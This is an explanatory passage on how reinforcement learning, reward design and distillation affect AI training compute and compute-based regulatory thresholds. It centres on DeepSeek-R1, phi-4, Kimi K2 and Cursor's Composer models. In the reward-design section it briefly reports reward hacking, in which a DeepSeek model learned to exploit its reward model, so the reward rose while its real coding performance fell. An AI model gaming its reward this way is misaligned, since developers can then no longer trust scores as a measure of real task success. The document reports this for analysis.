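Pretraining DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI estimated the compute used for R1's reinforcement learning and called the number of questions and attempts the biggest uncertainty in its calculation. It assumed 65,536 attempts per step, far more than the 512 DeepSeek used.

The chip-hours also rule the estimate out. Epoch AI gives the H800's top speed as 1.5 × 10^15 operations per second, so 101,000 hours could have produced at most

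101,000 × 3,600 × 1.5 × 10^15 ≈ 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP

even if every chip had run at full speed throughout. Chips run well below that in reinforcement learning, because they spend much of their time generating text one token at a time. Epoch AI's *R and D vs training compute* assumes 5 to 20 per cent of top speed, which would put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at roughly 1 to 3 per cent of pretraining compute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, give 3.75 per cent, which matches the share of chip-hours.

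The correction matters because the one-fifth figure has entered the policy debate, including through the Joint Research Centre study. By DeepSeek's own numbers, all of the post-training for R1-Zero and R1 took about 5.5 per cent as many chip-hours as pretraining. R1 is therefore a better example of a large gain from little compute than of post-training using most of a model's training compute. Its total training compute was about a third of the European threshold, although it roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tests.

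### What reward design involves

A reward has to be practical to compute millions of times and hard to earn without doing the task. Programs that check answers meet both conditions best, but someone still has to prepare the questions and the checks. For more than 7,600 programming problems, DeepSeek couldn't get the contest sites' hidden test cases, so it had an earlier model write programs that generated new ones. It discarded tests that correct solutions failed, then kept only the remaining tests that caught faulty solutions. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training set because it couldn't check them reliably.

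Most work doesn't have one right answer, but it can be scored with a rubric, a scoring guide like those DeepSeek used for V4, which a judge model applies to each attempt. A medical rubric, for example, might add points for asking about current medicines and deduct them for a wrong dose. Writing a rubric takes expert time, and flaws in either the rubric or the judge model make the score less reliable.

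Another option is to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts which answers people would prefer. For R1, DeepSeek built one for helpfulness from 66,000 pairs of answers. Its V3 model judged each pair four times, with the order shuffled, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear winner. It also balanced the lengths of winning and losing answers so that the reward model wouldn't learn to prefer long ones. DeepSeek trained a second reward model, for safety, on 106,000 answers labeled "safe" or "unsafe".

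A model trained against a reward model can learn to exploit its mistakes, a serious problem called reward hacking. In one DeepSeek run, the reward kept rising while the model's Codeforces performance fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 steps of R1's training and used no learned reward models for reasoning tasks.

Better reward models may now be widening the range of tasks that developers can train on. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's researchers credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants must write proofs, a kind of task that DeepSeek had left out.

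Training an agent with reinforcement learning requires an environment in which the model can act, as well as a reward. For a coding agent, the environment might contain a copy of a software project, a description of a bug, tools for editing files and running commands, and tests that pass only once the bug is gone. R1 had little training of this kind, and it improved on V3 less at fixing software bugs than at competitive programming. Its Codeforces rating was 2,029, against 1,134 for V3, but on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, it scored 49.2 per cent against V3's 42.0. DeepSeek explains that it did little reinforcement learning on software tasks because checking them took so long.

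Some companies can build training environments from their own products. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trained its first Composer model with reinforcement learning in a variety of development environments. According to the conference organiser AI Engineer, Cursor reused the cloud machines that run its customers' agents. These machines already load a user's code and let an agent change files safely. Some attempts finish at once while others take much longer, for example because they install a package, so Cursor also had to spread the work to keep its chips busy.

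More environments can make further training worthwhile. Cognition, which makes coding agents, reports in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* that its model kept improving with more training steps after the company greatly increased the number of environments and improved its data. The model also tended to overthink and check its work too often.

Developers can build environments or buy them from specialist firms, but they seldom publish what they pay. Either way, much of the cost is the labour of engineers and subject experts. Models increasingly do some of this work. For example, according to Epoch AI, the Chinese company Moonshot used models to generate tools, tasks and rubrics for training Kimi K2.

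### Separating the recipe from the compute

Khatri and colleagues ran the first large public study of how results improve with more reinforcement learning compute. They used more than 400,000 chip-hours, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems, and held back 1,000 of the problems for testing. They found that the share of test problems solved follows an S-shaped curve:

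R_C − R₀ = (A − R₀) × 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the score before training and R_C is the score after an amount of compute C. A is the ceiling that the score approaches, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For example, a model that starts at 30 per cent, with a ceiling of 60 per cent and B equal to 2, scores 45 per cent at C_mid. Doubling the compute brings it to 54 per cent, and doubling again to about 58. After that, more compute adds very little unless the developer raises the ceiling.

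The formula lets researchers judge a method early in a run. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of their largest run, and it closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. They could also compare methods by whether each one changed A or only how fast the curve rose.

| Choice | What changed |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Ceiling rose from 52 to 61 per cent |
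| Newer formulas for the update (CISPO or GSPO in place of DAPO) | Much higher ceiling |
| Reasoning limit of about 32,000 tokens, up from 14,000 | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| Larger batches of questions | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| A larger model | Much higher ceiling, and it passed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the training compute |
| Generating attempts continuously while training runs | Similar ceiling, much faster climb |
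| Different ways of scaling the advantages | Little difference |
| Dropping questions that the model already gets right 90 per cent of the time | Higher ceiling when tested early, mostly a faster climb in the final recipe |

The effect of each technique depends on which others are in use. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into one recipe and then reversed them one at a time. Most versions reached about the same ceiling and differed mainly in how fast they got there. Going back to the older update formula, for instance, lowered the slope B from 2.01 to 1.77. More precise arithmetic made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model under the new recipe, but it still helped a larger one. Because a technique can look essential in one setup and minor in another, it is hard to assign it a fixed compute-equivalent gain.

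Small experiments can mislead, because some methods that looked better with little compute fell behind as compute increased. The precision result is the most awkward for compute thresholds. The change in precision raised the performance ceiling by 9 points while adding little arithmetic, so two runs with nearly the same operation count could end up that far apart.

The study provides less evidence about reward design. Each curve holds the training questions fixed, and most of the experiments used mathematics problems with a simple right-or-wrong reward. Better questions or a new environment would produce a different curve, and nobody has published a comparable study of how much that changes the ceiling.

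### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model produces. Researchers disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. A model that has probability p of solving a problem on each try has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of solving it within k tries. At a success rate of 2 per cent, 128 tries give a chance of about 92 per cent. A base model might solve each of two problems 2 per cent of the time. If training raises the rate on one to 80 per cent and lowers the other to zero, the average score on a single try rises from 2 to 40 per cent. With 128 tries, though, the base model is likely to solve both problems, while the trained model can solve only one.

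*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. It compared several Qwen models and one of Meta's Llama models with versions trained with reinforcement learning. The trained models scored higher with one try, in some cases by nearly 30 per cent, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 per cent ahead at 128 tries. In one training run, the score on a single try rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while the score with 256 tries fell.

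Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 that the base model had solved. The result was the same for coding, where it's very hard to pass a full set of tests by guessing. They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, although they checked only two problems. By contrast, a model fine-tuned on R1's answers beat its base model however many tries the two were given, which suggests that training on a stronger model's answers can add something that this kind of reinforcement learning did not.

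Even if Yue and colleagues are right, the gain in reliability matters. A model that gets one answer in 128 right is useful only to someone who can tell which answer is right, which is easy enough for code with good tests but very hard for most other work. *DeepSeek-R1* comes close to their view of the ability's origin. It concludes that pretrained models already have "substantial potential" for complex reasoning and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute can bring it out.

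*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) recounts that Shao and colleagues showed in 2025 that Qwen2.5-Math improved substantially even with random or incorrect rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization* (2025) describes a follow-up that used the equivalent of a coin toss to reward each attempt in one version and rewarded only wrong answers in another. A coin toss contains no information about mathematics, so whatever improved the scores must have been in the model already.

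Researchers have offered different explanations. *Reasoning or Memorization* points to contamination, meaning that test questions had leaked into Qwen's earlier training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* also concludes that the model is recalling answers, and identifies layers in the network that seem to switch it from reasoning to memory. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) emphasizes the update rule more. It used training questions that don't appear in Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources, and found that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. If a model's most likely answer is usually right, making its outputs less varied can raise its score without teaching it anything. Whichever explanation is correct, a higher score for a Qwen model after reinforcement learning is weak evidence that the reward was well designed. Much of the public research, including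 most of the experiments by Yue and colleagues, uses these models.

Critics of the pass@k result reply that the training runs were too short. The coding model that Yue and colleagues tested had trained for 832 steps on 12,000 problems, against 10,400 steps for R1-Zero, and they leave open whether longer training would eventually beat the base model. Khatri and colleagues describe a 2025 project, ProRL, that tested this by training a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 chip-hours on a mix of reasoning tasks. Its developers reported that the model found solution methods its base model lacked. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026) argues that a curriculum, which controls the order and difficulty of the training questions, can also take a model beyond its base.

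The evidence for a fixed limit is therefore weak. Yue and colleagues showed that several common methods in early 2025 narrowed the range of problems a model could solve, and suggested longer training and practice with tools as possible ways past this. Developers have since put much of their effort into both. Whether reinforcement learning can add abilities affects forecasts. If it only made existing abilities reliable, a forecaster could estimate the most it could add by giving the base model a few hundred tries at each problem. That estimate would be too low if it can add new ones.

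### Reinforcement learning is no longer cheap

The essay *How Well Does RL Scale* estimates that reinforcement learning added only about 1 per cent to the training compute of the first reasoning models, although their best results may have needed 30 times as much compute per answer. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which scored about as well as R1, used 140,000 chip-hours for reinforcement learning, less than 1 per cent of the compute for its base model. However, Nvidia had first trained it on R1's answers, so it already had some reasoning ability when reinforcement learning began.

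Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that raising spending on reinforcement learning from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to increase that spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* still described the amounts as generally small next to pretraining.

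Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, also from 2025, tried to estimate the growth rate. OpenAI had said that o3 used ten times the training compute of o1, released four months earlier, and Epoch AI took this to mean compute for reasoning training. If it kept growing tenfold every three to five months, it would reach the scale of the largest training runs, above 10^26 FLOP, by about 2026. Growth would then have to slow to the rate for training compute as a whole, about fourfold a year.

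This projection depends on two uncertain numbers. The growth rate comes largely from a single pair of models, and the starting point is an estimate for R1 that DeepSeek's later figures contradict. Even if the true starting point was five times lower, growth at the assumed rate would make up the difference in only two to four months.

The leading American labs don't publish how much compute they use for reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't tell directly whether they have reached that point. The available reports suggest that this compute has increased greatly. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* says that major gains now come from more reinforcement learning compute and that the labs are concentrating on scaling it, while pretraining is also still improving.

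The clearest public example is Cursor's Composer 1.5, released in February 2026. Cursor scaled reinforcement learning 20 times further than for the first Composer, on the same pretrained model, according to Plushcap's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, a summary of Cursor's announcement. The new version did better in Cursor's own tests, especially on hard coding tasks. Digital Applied's *Cursor Composer 1.5* (2026), a guide to the model, says that post-training used more compute than pretraining. If nearly all of that post-training compute went to reinforcement learning, the first Composer's reinforcement learning must have used at least 5 per cent as much compute as its pretraining.

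Under a rule that counts only pretraining compute, as Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024, both versions of Composer would have the same figure. If the rule counted all training compute, the newer version would have a figure nearly twice as high, or higher. The choice between these rules hardly affected the total when R1 came out, but it could determine whether a model like Composer 1.5 crosses a threshold.

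Even counting a company's whole training run leaves out a lot of its compute. Epoch AI's *R and D vs training compute* examined spending that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed before going public, and found that final training runs accounted for less than half of research and development compute at both. The rest includes tests of different rewards, environments and training recipes.

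Pretraining still matters. For Composer 2, Cursor moved to a stronger base model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and continued pretraining it on a code-rich data mix before starting reinforcement learning. Cursor's *Composer 2 technical report* found that lowering the pretraining loss led to better results after reinforcement learning. In May 2026, the company released Composer 2.5, which uses the same Kimi checkpoint. Chowdhry (2026), in *Cursor*, reports that Cursor credited the model's improvement to larger-scale training, more advanced environments and new learning methods, without separating their contributions.

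## Models trained on other models' output: phi-4, Kimi K2 and distilled students

Kimi K2.5, the base for Cursor's recent models, belongs to a series that Moonshot trained partly on text, tools and tasks generated by other models. Leading developers increasingly use such material. A student model can learn more from it per training operation than from ordinary text. But the teacher model also required compute, which a threshold may not count.

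### Learning from probabilities and from text

In the original form of distillation, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. Ordinary pretraining gives a model one correct next token at each position. A teacher gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and the student learns to match them all by minimising

L = −Σₐ p_T(a) · log p_S(a)

where p_T(a) and p_S(a) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token a. Ordinary training uses the same formula, with p_T equal to 1 for the token that came next in the text and 0 for all others.

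Suppose a sentence begins "The conference took place in" and the original text continues with "Geneva". The teacher might assign a probability of 30 per cent to Geneva, 20 per cent to Vienna and 15 per cent to Paris. A student learning from raw text would need many similar sentences to learn these probabilities. Training on the teacher's output gives it all of them from this one sentence, with no more computation in its own training. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute.

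The other form of distillation uses only text written by the teacher, as Orca and s1 did. A written token carries less information than a full set of probabilities, but text is easier to get. Companies that sell access to a model usually return its text and at most a few of its probabilities, so a rival can seldom train on the full set. With text, a developer can also choose the topics, discard wrong answers and reuse the rest for later students.

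Abdin, Eldan and colleagues argue in *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) that model-written text may also be easier to learn from. A person may work out a problem elsewhere and start the written solution with the final answer, which a model can't learn to predict from the words before it. When a model writes the solution, it predicts each token from the ones before it. Model-written text is also closer in style to what the student will later have to produce. A model may not recall a fact in a chat if the fact appears only in web forums, and rewriting it as a chat answer makes it easier for the model to use.

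### phi-4: synthetic text in pretraining

Microsoft's Phi models are the best-known attempt to build pretraining around text generated by other models. In 2023, the company generated about 20 billion tokens of "textbook-like" material for phi-1.5 from 20,000 chosen topics. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) concluded that a good dataset needs someone to select topics, find gaps in the model's knowledge and revise the material repeatedly, as well as computing power.

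phi-4, from December 2024, has 14 billion parameters. Microsoft made 50 types of synthetic dataset for it, mostly by variations on the same procedure:

1. It collected "seeds", such as passages from web pages, books and code with high educational value, and questions from forums. A model answered each question several times. Microsoft dropped questions on which all the answers agreed, as too easy, and those on which the answers were entirely inconsistent, as too hard or unclear. It treated the most common answer to each remaining question as correct.
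2. A model turned the passages into exercises, discussions and worked reasoning.
3. A model criticised the drafts against a rubric and rewrote them.
4. For code, a model also worked backwards from an existing program to the instruction that might have produced it. Microsoft kept the pair only if code regenerated from that instruction closely matched the original.
5. Where possible, programs ran the code and tested it.

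The procedure still depends on good human writing. Abdin and colleagues found that small errors in a seed could badly damage the documents made from it, and that questions from people were substantially more effective than synthetic ones.

Several experiments tested how far synthetic text could replace web text. In one, a model trained on 12 passes through the synthetic text scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, than a model trained on 4 passes and more new web pages. Both models trained on the same total number of tokens. Microsoft also trained 13-billion-parameter models without ordinary web text. The table gives their scores relative to phi-3-medium, an earlier model of similar size trained on both kinds of text.

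| Training data | MMLU | MATH | HumanEval (coding) | TriviaQA (facts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text only | +0.8 | +4.9 | +12.1 | −14.8 |
| Synthetic text and rewritten web pages | +0.3 | +8.1 | +13.3 | −7.7 |

The gains in mathematics and coding came with a large loss of factual knowledge, and the models trained only on synthetic text also made things up more often. Microsoft therefore kept some web text. Synthetic text made up 40 per cent of the training tokens in the final mix, with nearly 14 passes over the same material. The rest was code (20 per cent), rewritten web pages (15 per cent), ordinary web text (15 per cent) and sources such as books and academic papers (10 per cent).

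phi-4 beat its teacher, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on some tests of reasoning. It scored 56.1 per cent on GPQA against GPT-4o's 50.6, and 80.4 on MATH against 74.6. It also outscored much larger models on American school mathematics contests from November 2024, which took place after Microsoft had finished collecting its data, so leaked questions can't explain that result. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it scored 3.0 per cent against GPT-4o's 39.4.

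This pattern probably arose because Microsoft used majority voting, revision and code tests to make phi-4's training text more reliable than a single attempt by its teacher, GPT-4o. In post-training, Microsoft also searched solutions for single tokens that sharply changed the chance of a right answer, and trained phi-4 to prefer the better token at those points. These methods can improve reasoning, but they can't supply facts that the training text leaves out.

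Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic data took about 25 per cent as much compute as phi-4's pretraining. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) gives the number of training tokens as 9.8 trillion, so pretraining took about

6 × (14 × 10^9) × (9.8 × 10^12) ≈ 8.2 × 10^23 FLOP

and a quarter of that is about 2 × 10^23. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's size, so the estimate can only be rough. Abdin and colleagues put the synthetic text at about 400 billion tokens in one place and, with the rewritten web pages, at 580 billion in another. At 2N operations per token, Epoch AI's figure would fit a teacher that uses roughly 180 to 260 billion parameters for each token, or a smaller one if Microsoft discarded many drafts.

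Including the compute used to generate synthetic data brings phi-4's total to only about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold. Epoch AI describes phi-4 as a relatively extreme case because so much of its training data was synthetic. So for most models, generation probably adds a share smaller than a quarter, and the larger omission is the compute used to train the teacher model.

### Kimi K2: tools, tasks and rubrics

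Moonshot used model-written material in pretraining Kimi K2 and in teaching it to act as an agent. The model has about a trillion parameters, uses 32 billion of them for each token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute.

To get more out of good pretraining text without repeating it word for word, a model rewrote articles in different styles, and automatic checks compared the meaning of each version with the original. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports a test on an early version of the model. Training for ten passes over the original text gave 23.8 per cent on SimpleQA, ten passes over a single rewritten version gave 27.4, and one pass over each of ten rewritten versions gave 28.9. Better data therefore raised the score by about 5 points for roughly the same training compute, not counting the compute used for rewriting.

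Agent training needed different material, because few people write down every step of a long task that uses tools. Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub and had models invent over 20,000 more, in fields such as financial trading and robot control. It created thousands of agents by combining different instructions with different sets of tools. For each agent, models wrote tasks and a rubric for judging success.

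To produce an example, one model played the agent and another played the user, with its own personality and way of talking. A simulator returned results from the tools, tracked what had changed and sometimes made a tool fail. A judge model then checked the whole attempt against the rubric, and Moonshot kept only attempts that passed. For coding tasks, where a simulation might be wrong about what a program does, Moonshot ran the code on real machines. The pipeline produced tens of thousands of examples for fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on them, Moonshot used reinforcement learning in real and synthetic environments.

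Moonshot's pipeline need not have taken much compute, even with many discarded attempts. If Moonshot kept 50,000 examples and the models generated 200,000 tokens for each, including discarded attempts, a model of K2's size would have used about 6.4 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.02 per cent of pretraining compute. K2 scored 65.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, against 38.8 per cent for a March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3. Moonshot had also changed the pretraining data, the training algorithm and the reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show how much the pipeline contributed.

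Outsiders can't easily fill that gap. According to *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), technical reports from Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and others describe synthetic data as central to reinforcement learning for agents, but the companies release neither the data nor a detailed account of how they made it.

Newer pipelines need even less human input. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a November report on a family of open-source models, describes a pipeline that starts with only the name of a field, such as flight booking, and builds a working environment with checked tasks. The pipeline maps which tools need another tool's output, then creates each task by following a path through the map, so a task can't call for a tool that doesn't exist.

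### DeepSeek-R1's students

DeepSeek's experiments give the most direct comparison between learning from a teacher and learning by practice. Without using reinforcement learning, the company fine-tuned six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on the 800,000 examples it had made while training R1. It also trained the base version of Qwen2.5-32B directly with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. The table shows four of the students, the directly trained model and R1. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, and all scores are percentages.

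| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Student, Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter student beat the directly trained model by 25.6 points on AIME and 17 on LiveCodeBench, and training it probably took less compute. If reinforcement learning attempts averaged 8,000 tokens, the direct run took about 10^22 FLOP. Training the student for three passes over 800,000 examples of 5,000 tokens each would take about 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a quarter as much.

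That comparison leaves out the far larger amount of compute that went into R1 and its base model. Distillation needed little compute for the student because DeepSeek had already trained the teacher. Small models also seem poor at finding these methods on their own. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that early attempts at reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters did not meaningfully improve AIME scores, because the models began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. A later run on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model did work, but it reached only 22.3 per cent.

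According to Epoch AI, Meta distilled the small and medium-sized Llama 4 models from Llama 4 Behemoth, a much larger model that it never released. A law that covers only the training run of each released model would leave out the compute used to train Behemoth.

### One student, several totals

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, give a formula for the full compute of a student that learns from probabilities. In a slightly simplified form it is

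C ≈ 6·N_S·D_S + g · 2·N_T·D_S + a · 6·N_T·D_T

N_S and N_T are the parameter counts of the student and the teacher, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens they train on. The first term is the compute used to train the student, the second is the compute the teacher uses to produce probabilities for the student's text, and the third is the compute used to train the teacher. The numbers g and a range from 0 to 1 and set how much of the teacher's compute to include. If the student learns from text the teacher writes instead of from its probabilities, the second term becomes 2·N_T times the number of tokens written.

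A hypothetical student model has 30 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens. Its teacher uses 200 billion parameters per token and was trained on 30 trillion tokens. The teacher generates 4 trillion tokens for the student, and the developer keeps 1 trillion of them.

| Compute included | Added (10^24 FLOP) | Running total (10^24 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 1.8 | 1.8 |
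| Writing the text that the developer kept | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| Writing the text that it discarded | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| A tenth of the teacher's training | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| The rest of the teacher's training | 32.4 | 39.4 |

The same student's training compute ranges from 1.8 × 10^24 to 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, depending on the counting rule. It passes the European threshold only if the rule assigns it more than about 18 per cent of the teacher's training compute. As with Orca and GPT-4, no share is obviously right.

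Learning from the teacher's probabilities would change the middle of the table, because the teacher would have to process all 10 trillion tokens. That takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the compute of the student's own training. A developer can save the results and reuse them for other students, in which case the rule also has to divide that compute among them.

Epoch AI notes that the EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, while the American executive order of 2023, since revoked, did not. A developer that buys synthetic text from another company may be unable to calculate this compute, because it doesn't know the size of the model that generated the text. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical way to tell whether a company has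 used distillation to stay below a threshold.

### The distillation disputes of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It called distillation, the use of one model to teach another, a legitimate and widely used method, and said that leading AI developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. But it objected that the three companies had broken its terms of service and regional restrictions to copy Claude's abilities.

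In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation, that operators it linked to Alibaba had extracted 28 million Claude responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) wrote *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* for the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

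In an advisory on 8 September, several American government agencies also accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models. The next day, China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

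Both sides agree that distillation is common, but they disagree about whether these companies did it without permission and how much it helped them. The published numbers provide little evidence on the second question. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that the disclosures don't measure how large a part distillation plays in China's AI industry. A count of exchanges also doesn't show how many of them a company used in training, or what its model would have scored without them.

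ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred his researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result, according to Stan's *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (2026). His choice suggests that developers expected distillation to benefit them.

Even distillation on the alleged scale would add little to a student's operation count. If the 16 million exchanges averaged 5,000 tokens, training the hypothetical student above once on all of them would take about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1 per cent of its training compute. DeepSeek needed only 800,000 examples to train R1's students.

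### How far a student can get

Distillation still depends on a large training run somewhere. Busbridge and colleagues tested students and teachers of between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, measuring how well each predicted text. When they counted the teacher's training, a single student always did worse than a model of the same size given ordinary training with the whole budget. Distillation beat ordinary training only if the teacher already existed or had other uses, and only up to a certain amount of student training, which rose with the student's size. A better teacher helped only up to a point, beyond which the student could no longer imitate it well and its own results got worse.

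A student can still outperform its teacher when the developer has a good way to select the teacher's answers. phi-4 did so in mathematics and science. The same happened during R1's training, when a fresh copy of the base model was trained on an intermediate version's correct answers and then outscored that version on AIME. In both cases, the selection added information that the teacher's raw output lacked about which answers were likely to be right.

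Repeated copying loses material unless fresh information is added. Suppose a fact appears in one document in a million, and a model writes a million new documents that, on average, preserve the frequency of every fact. There is a 37 per cent chance that none contains the fact. If none does, a student trained only on those documents can't learn it, and neither can any later student in the chain. Microsoft's synthetic-only model showed a similar weakness after one generation, with its 14.8-point drop on TriviaQA. Adding rewritten web pages roughly halved the drop. Moonshot rewrote each of its large knowledge collections at most twice. *Kimi K2* treats it as unsettled whether synthetic data can keep improving models at larger scales without adding factual errors.

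The best open models have also tended to stay somewhat behind the best closed ones. Kimi K2 trailed Claude Opus 4 on SWE-bench Verified, by 65.8 per cent to 72.5, but beat it on LiveCodeBench. In Moonshot's own tests, Kimi K3, the 2026 successor to K2, was behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but ahead of every other model tested. This gap would be expected if the developers of open models learned partly from stronger models, but having fewer chips could also produce it. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that surpassing human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

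A compute threshold can therefore still cover the first model to reach a new level of ability but not the distilled students that follow. In January 2025, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6 per cent on AIME, against 63.6 for o1-mini, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. The student's own training compute, including Alibaba's pretraining of the base model, was about a third of the European threshold.

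## More capability from similar base models: GPT-4o to o3 and Claude 3.5 to 3.7

DeepSeek and Moonshot release their base models, so outsiders can compare a model's abilities before and after post-training. OpenAI and Anthropic keep theirs private, so outsiders could not tell how much of their progress came from better pretraining until the companies published their models' pretraining losses. OpenAI did this on 22 November 2026 for its main models since GPT-3.5, and Anthropic did it for Claude on 4 December. Some of these models have almost the same loss but very different abilities.

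### What the two companies measured

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes pretraining as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large dataset. He thinks most other techniques harness the intelligence that pretraining creates. He therefore wants developers to track how well their base models predict text, and proposes using that measure in shared safety standards.

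His measure is log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation: look up the probability that the model gave to each correct next token, take the negative natural logarithm, and average the results. In symbols,

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where n is the number of tokens and p is the probability of token xᵢ given the tokens before it. If a model gives one correct token a probability of 50 per cent and the next one 25 per cent, the two losses are 0.69 and 1.39, and the average is 1.04. On this definition, a loss of 0.904, the figure for GPT-4o, corresponds to a typical probability of about 40 per cent for the right token. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, has a loss of 0.761, or about 47 per cent.

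OpenAI used a fixed set of text from its own codebase, held out of training. Private code is a sensible choice because it is less likely than public text to have leaked into the training data. Anthropic also measures loss on its own code, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news item.

The two companies' loss values can't be compared with each other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's loss is 0.279 and GPT-4o's is 0.904, but that doesn't show that Claude is the better predictor, because some code is much easier to predict than other code. The values also depend on how each company divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and each model's losses add up to 270. If one company's software splits the passage into 300 tokens, the average loss is 0.90. If the other's splits it into 250 longer tokens, the average is 1.08. An outsider can compare only the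 shapes of the two companies' curves.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

A separate measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), tracks ability by combining a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Anthropic's own version gives slightly different results. The table shows both sets of scores, with Epoch AI's 90 per cent intervals in brackets. The losses and Anthropic's scores come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of Anthropic's charts.

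| Model | Release | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 (124.2–130.7) |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 (145.3–148.5) |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 (134.9–139.4) |
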